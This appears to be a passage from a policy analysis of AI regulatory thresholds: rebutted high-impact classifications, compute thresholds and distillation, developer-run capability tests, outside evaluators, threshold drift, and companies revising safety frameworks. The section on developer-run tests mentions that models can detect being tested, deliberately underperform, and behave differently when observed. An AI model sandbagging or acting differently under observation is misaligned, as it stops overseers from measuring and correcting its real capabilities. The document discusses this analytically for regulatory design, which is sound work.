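Another 110 systems are labelled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial copy of the data. These systems fall under OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but an agency has judged that they do not need the safeguards. There is about one of them for every four that agencies labelled high-impact. Many of these judgements may be correct, since agencies can rebut the presumption, but they are the obvious place for an auditor to start.

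An agency can also admit that a use is high-impact and waive some of the safeguards for it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report these waivers, but GovExec's totals do not include them, though the number would be useful alongside the 110. A waiver needs a written justification and leaves the system on the high-impact list, whereas relabelling takes it off. An agency with no waivers and 30 rebutted presumptions may have relabelled systems because that was easier.

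### Keeping a model below a compute line

A developer would have trouble lying about training compute for long, because an inspector can check the figure. It could more easily lower the figure without lying. The main legal question is whether computation spent on one model should count towards another model's total.

The clearest example is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce answers and then trains a smaller model, the student, on them. The student gains some of the teacher's ability with far less computation than the teacher needed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's commercial reasoning model o1-mini on a mathematics competition.

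A numerical example shows the difficulty for a regulator. The teacher is the earlier model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated.

| What the regulator counts | Operations | Compared with the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 9 × 10^23 | Below |
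| Plus the teacher's work in writing the tokens | 1.7 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus the teacher's own training | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The AI Act's preamble counts the production of artificial training data, so it would include the second row, but the student would still be at about a sixth of the threshold. Counting the teacher's training in full would put the student over the threshold, along with every hobbyist's model trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. As a compromise, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation itself cost more than 5 million dollars in compute. That would exempt the hobbyists' models, but also any student distilled for less that had learned the one dangerous skill its maker wanted.

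Modifying an existing model raises the same problem. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, the threshold for the 400-billion-parameter model is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Two affiliated companies that each added 10^25 operations would both fall below it unless the authorities combined their totals. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications together with the original run.

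Even for a single developer, the total depends on which training stages are counted. A main training run of 8 × 10^24 operations followed by 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) comes to 1.1 × 10^25. The model is above the EU's threshold if both stages count, but below it if only the main run counts, as Heim and Koessler would prefer. A published rule on which stages to count would remove this choice, and requiring developers to keep logs would let an inspector check the total.

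No developer is known to have kept a model under a compute threshold just to avoid the law, but such a case would be hard to recognise because companies also have commercial reasons to use less compute. They distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they look for efficient training methods because chips are expensive. A regulator that had to prove an intention to evade would usually fail. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better remedy because it depends on what the model can do and how many people use it, and doesn't require proof of intent.

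### Tests that the developer runs

Capability tests avoid these accounting disputes, because a distilled model that can break into a network is as dangerous as any other model that can, and should cross the same threshold. But models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and they can perform below their full ability. A deliberately poor result may look the same as a real lack of ability, so repeating the test doesn't necessarily expose it.

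The developer also selects many of the tests, decides how much to spend on them and interprets the results. Suppose a borderline model has a 50% chance of passing each of three equally reasonable tests, and the results are independent. A developer that runs only one test gets a reassuring failure half the time. One that runs all three and chooses which result to report can report a failure 87.5% of the time without falsifying anything. Committing to the tests in advance and publishing every result would remove this advantage, but the developer would still be tempted to choose easy thresholds or weak tools.

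The pressure to report a low result depends on the consequences of a high one. OpenAI could still release GPT-6 Astra after giving it the top cyber rating. A developer that would have to keep a highly rated model off the market would have much more to gain from a lenient test.

Two companies have recently responded to such doubts by bringing in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would get access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential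 information and ask for delays.

Access to a developer's model and full test records could solve problems that outside testing can't. An evaluator can find tests that the developer left out of its report, repeat a test with better tools, or look for signs that the model behaves differently when there are cues that it is being observed. Detecting deliberate underperformance remains difficult, but the evaluator has more evidence than a final score.

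The comparison with banks is a little generous, because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't choose a different one. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed on the terms with them, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish. METR works with both companies, which helps it compare them but also shows how few groups can do this work. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has some reason to soften its criticism. A law that guaranteed access and limited redactions would weaken that incentive.

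### Dividing a project to avoid an assessment

This sort of avoidance was a problem in European environmental law long before AI. Since the 1980s, an EU directive has required an environmental assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects. For many kinds of project, member states may set thresholds, such as a number of hectares. A developer can then split a large project into smaller ones that each fall below the threshold, and avoid the delay and expense of an assessment.

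The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Commission v Ireland* (1999). Ireland required an environmental assessment for new peat extraction only if it covered at least 50 hectares. Machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive, and valuable bogs were disappearing, yet not one peat project had been assessed. The court held that a country could not set a threshold so high that it exempted practically a whole class of projects in advance. Countries also had to consider a project's nature and location as well as its size, since a few hectares of rare bog may matter more than 100 hectares of ordinary farmland.

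Madrid handled the reconstruction of its ring road as a series of separate projects. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA* (2008), the court ruled that splitting a project could not be used to get around the directive. If the projects together were likely to have significant effects, authorities had to take their combined effect into account. The court did not require proof that the city had meant to cheat, which regulators often cannot provide.

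The European Commission's draft guidelines on combined AI systems use similar reasoning to treat linked tools as one system. Courts could also apply it to a chain of modifications by affiliated companies. It works less well for distillation, because the student model is a separate product that may compete with its teacher, and someone still has to decide how much of the teacher's history to attribute to the student. Environmental cases also show that a ruling can come too late, after the road has opened or the bog has been drained. Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to undo.

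### What would show which threshold holds up

Nobody has measured gaming under all four approaches in a way that allows a fair comparison. Local Law 144 has the most evidence against it, partly because researchers could look for public documents. No comparable study of the AI Act's filter is possible before its rules start to apply in December 2027.

The most useful evidence would come from random inspections of organisations that classified themselves below a threshold. New York could randomly select 100 employers that say the law doesn't cover their hiring software and examine how the software affects their hiring decisions. If 30 were wrong, the share of all such employers who are wrong would probably be between about 21% and 40%. European authorities could do the same with systems that providers exempt through the filter, and OMB could do so with the 110 rebutted presumptions. For models,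 inspectors would recalculate the compute of some that developers placed below the compute threshold, and outside evaluators would retest some that received a low capability rating.

Inspectors should also check a sample from above each threshold, because honest mistakes tend to go in both directions. If 30 of 100 low classifications were wrong but only two of 100 high ones were, self-interest would be a better explanation than confusion. The test isn't perfect, because a cautious organization may classify itself too high on purpose, as Veterans Affairs may have done with its voice bot.

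Lawful redesign wouldn't appear in these error rates, because the classification would be correct, but it might appear as bunching just below a threshold. If about ten models a year would normally fall just below 10^25 operations and ten just above, a change to 17 below and three above after the law took effect would suggest that developers were deliberately staying below the threshold. Inspectors would need the developers' own records to detect this, since outside estimates of compute are too rough to separate 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. For hiring tools, inspectors could look for employers that lowered the tool's official weight shortly after the rule appeared, and check whether the same people still got interviews.

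## How each threshold drifts out of date

A threshold can go wrong even when everyone applies it honestly. Over time a gap can open between what it catches and what its authors wanted it to catch. This drift has three main causes:

- Technology changes. A small developer can now train a model that only the richest companies could have trained a few years ago.
- Interpretation changes. A court or regulator reads the same words more broadly or more narrowly than before.
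- Lawmakers or companies move the line. They may do it to correct earlier drift, but also to cut costs or keep up with competitors.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better data and training methods steadily reduce the computation that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

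where $C_0$ is the original requirement. Suppose an ability took 10^25 FLOP of training in 2024 and the requirement falls threefold each year. In 2026 the same ability takes 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24. A model with that ability would be at about a ninth of the EU's threshold, although it would be just as dangerous as before.

Threefold is near the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or a three- to fourfold fall each year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models, not training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between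 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | FLOP needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2× | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| The example above | 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 |
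| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 50× | 4.0 × 10^21 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

These estimates are uncertain. Researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. A line fitted to a handful of models can have almost any slope, and Epoch AI found published error bars running from 1.1× to 300× a year.

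*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. It finds that both changes help more in larger training runs. If that is right, a developer with a small budget gains less than the headline rates suggest. But the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18, and Epoch AI thinks that better data also explains much of the progress. Even if the compute needed for a given level of performance only halved each year, it would fall by three quarters in two years.

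The same formula shows how much notice a fixed threshold gives. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with $C_0$ operations, developers can reproduce it below a threshold $L$ after

$$t = \frac{\log(C_0/L)}{\log r}$$

years. Say the first such model takes 10^27 operations. At a threefold yearly fall, other developers could reproduce the ability below the EU's 10^25 after about four years, and at a tenfold fall after two. For the American threshold of 10^26, the figures are about two years and one. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, but afterwards the threshold would no longer catch every model with the ability.

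*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators would have to lower a threshold as training becomes more efficient. Eventually lowering it would stop working, because dangerous training would fit on small groups of chips that nobody monitors, or even on a single consumer graphics card.

### Post-training and time to think

The total number of training operations has also become a worse guide to a model's ability. In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter explained that when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

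The main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though OpenAI has not confirmed that figure or that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 think longer before answering.

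A developer that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations could use a tenth more to train it to reason and still be at 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. The EU counts these post-training operations, but it gives every operation the same weight, however much ability it adds.

At the time, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last, since reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would match it after one tenfold increase and be ten times as large after two. Reasoning training's current share of compute is hard to estimate because Epoch AI still found too little public data in 2026 to work out a trend.

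*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to the computation a model uses to answer. A model with 400 billion parameters that writes a million tokens on a problem uses about 8 × 10^17 operations. That is less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold, but it can determine whether the model solves the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, and none of that work would add to its training total.

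If the threshold also counted the operations used to run a model, the same model could be above the line for one customer and below it for another, because the total depends on how much each user spends. Search tools and coding software also make a model more capable without any training. It makes more sense for testers to give a model good tools and a generous budget when they measure what it can do. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for choosing which models to examine, but warns that it may become less useful even for that.

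### More models above the same line

Rising budgets cause drift in the opposite direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on its best model in 2023 would spend 2.5 × 10^27 in 2026, or 250 times the EU's threshold. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025.

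So the EU's threshold catches more and more models that are far from the frontier, while it may miss models with abilities that alarmed people two years ago. Whether the EU should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models grow. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out, and catching such models may require a lower threshold.

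The text of the law allows both. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art", and the listed reasons include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In the example above, raising the threshold to 10^26 would halve the notice regulators get.

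The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but the criteria for systemic risk as an item to postpone, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The official text of 27 July keeps the 2024 figure, and no amendment appears to have followed by early December.

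Article 51 sets no date for reviewing the threshold, which makes delay easy. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold between reviews (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

The Commission's power to designate individual models is meant to cover those that a fixed threshold misses. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations. ESM3 also exceeded the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. The change of government removed that threshold when President Trump revoked the order, though ESM3's capabilities stayed the same.

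### What the 2021 list did not foresee

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the law was still a draft, so the negotiators could respond without amending a law already passed. Since the Act came into force, changes have required either one of its updating powers or new legislation.

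| Provision | What it allows or requires | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 112(1) | A yearly review of Annex III and the list of banned practices | One review, which proposed no change to Annex III |
| Article 112(2) | A review of Annex III's eight area headings by 2 August 2028, then every four years | Not yet due |
| Article 7 | The Commission can add, change or remove uses within the eight areas | No known use |
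| Article 6(3) | The Commission can add or change conditions of the filter | No known use |
| Article 51(3) | The Commission can change the compute threshold | No known use |

The Commission makes the changes in the last three rows by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. They normally have three months to object and can take three more.

The European Commission sent its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to the Council on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. Most of the evidence in it dates from 2025. The Commission consulted member states, read 547 responses to a public consultation and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents. Many member states saw no need to change Annex III and thought it too early to judge a list whose rules did not yet apply.

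About a fifth of respondents to the consultation suggested new uses or areas. The Commission decided to monitor several of them, including tenant screening, debt collection, insurance other than life and health, and AI companions (chatbots that offer friendship or emotional support). It called for more evidence of actual harm before changing the list.

Under Article 7, a new use can be added only if it belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. Tenant screening could plausibly join the entries on essential services. AI companions are much harder to place, since they don't decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa. The European Commission found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the current entries, though those that manipulate people harmfully may already be illegal and those that recognise emotions may be high-risk.

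If companions need a new area, only legislation can add it. The European Commission's *Article 112* lets the Commission wait until August 2028 to report on the area headings. Lawmakers passed this year's amendments to the AI Act in less than eight months. If they moved at the same speed after an August 2028 report, companions would join the list in spring 2029 at the earliest. The Act's Advisory Forum did discuss companions on 16 November as a possible topic for its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

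Legislation has been quicker in one case. The review found that the Act's bans did not cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers happened to be negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI for other reasons, so they added a ban to it. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

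The same law slowed any correction of Annex III. The Commission and the member states want practical experience before they change the list, and lawmakers delayed that experience by 16 months when they postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the delay is just as much a problem for people who think the list is too short.

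### Old words and new readings

An effect-based test needs no amendment when a lender replaces a points table with a neural network. The EU wrote "significantly affects" into law in 1995, before anyone drove for an app and when few people had online accounts. Courts have since applied nearly the same words to Uber's fares and to a restricted account on X.

A drawback of leaving a threshold to the courts is that it can move without warning. The CJEU's interpretations normally apply from the day a rule took effect, so credit agencies learned from *SCHUFA* in December 2023 that Article 22 of the GDPR may have covered their scores since 2018. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed an earlier ruling on ride allocation even though neither the GDPR nor the effect on drivers had changed.

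Both rulings extended protection, but another court could narrow it again. Legislatures can change the threshold further and faster. California cut most human-reviewed decisions out of its rules before businesses had to comply, Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it applied, and the EU may still rewrite Article 22. California's agency gave simpler compliance as one of its reasons, which is a legitimate concern but unrelated to whether reviewed decisions had become less harmful.

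An effect-based test adapts well when new technology does an old job, such as judging an applicant, but badly when the technology does something that never involved a decision. Article 22, for example, applies only to decisions about a person. A companion chatbot that worsens a lonely man's depression may affect him more than a refused loan would, but Article 22 doesn't cover this because the chatbot hasn't decided anything about him.

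### Companies that rewrite their own thresholds

A company can change its safety policy whenever it wants, and several have done so repeatedly. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would handle it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Five months later Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI still has to address persuasion in Europe because it signed the EU's code of practice.

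OpenAI also reserved the option to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change, to check first that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every developer adopted this rule, the least careful one would strongly influence the others.

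Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. The amended standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic planned to improve these protections in preparation for the next level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it. The revised standard may have been more realistic, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed it because of new insight into the threat or only because it could not meet the original in time.

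The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It said that it was hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold, and argued that a pause by one careful company would do little good if its competitors continued. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned that without fixed triggers, danger could build up gradually, with no single event to alert people. The risk reports Anthropic now publishes can contain more information than a level on a scale, but readers have to notice for themselves if the argument for safety has become weaker.

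Some revisions add protection, such as Google DeepMind's tracked levels of April 2026, which start precautions earlier than before. Companies also have to revise thresholds that their models have outgrown, as OpenAI now must in cybersecurity. Anthropic's rewritten policy had already reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and no regulator revises its rules nearly as quickly.

California's SB 53 mildly restrains such changes by requiring a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A stronger rule would delay any weakening until after the next release, so that a company couldn't relax a requirement for a model about to fail it.

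### Speed and direction

| Approach | Who can correct it | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Effect-based test | Courts and legislatures | The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 five and a half years after it took effect |
| Use list | The Commission within the eight areas, otherwise the legislature | No change to Annex III's uses through the Commission's powers in over two years |
| Training compute | The Commission in the EU, mostly legislatures in the United States | No change in the EU after more than a year of discussion |
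| Capability threshold | The company | Changes within months, and once eight days before a release |

The compute threshold goes out of date fastest, because the technology advances several-fold a year and the number has not changed. It would also be the easiest to correct, since the Commission would only have to replace one figure. Effect-based tests change slowly, but so do the harms they cover. For example, being refused a loan hurts about as much as it did in 1995. Capability thresholds need the least correction for new technology, because the ability to break into power companies is dangerous however little it costs to develop. Their weakness is that the company that changes the threshold also benefits from the change.

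The speed of revision alone is therefore weak evidence of which threshold ages best. A useful record would list, for every review, when someone first reported a gap, when the decision was made, the evidence behind it, and whether the change put more or less AI under safeguards. If a company loosened its thresholds nine times out of ten, usually in the month before a release, new evidence about risk would be an unlikely explanation.

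The record should also show how much each threshold misses. Every year, investigators could take 50 serious incidents and check whether the relevant threshold covered the system involved. If a use list covered 40 of the 50 in 2027 but only 25 in 2030, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance. The investigators would have to draw the incidents from the same kinds of sources each year, since a new reporting duty could change the mix of incidents.

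The European Commission could not do this in its first review. It worked mainly from a database of short summaries based on news reports. The summaries were often too brief to classify an incident, so the Commission gave few percentages and used phrases such as "substantial portion" instead. About a tenth of the 3,791 incidents fell near the areas in Annex III, and a "considerable number" of those did not clearly fit the list. Political disinformation was the most prominent example.

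Better records also depend on someone checking them. According to Uuk, in November 2026 several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what AI developers report about compute and test results. The Commission's second yearly review is due in 2026 but does not appear to have come out by early December. If it sorts incidents into the same categories and gives exact numbers, later reviews can measure drift against it.
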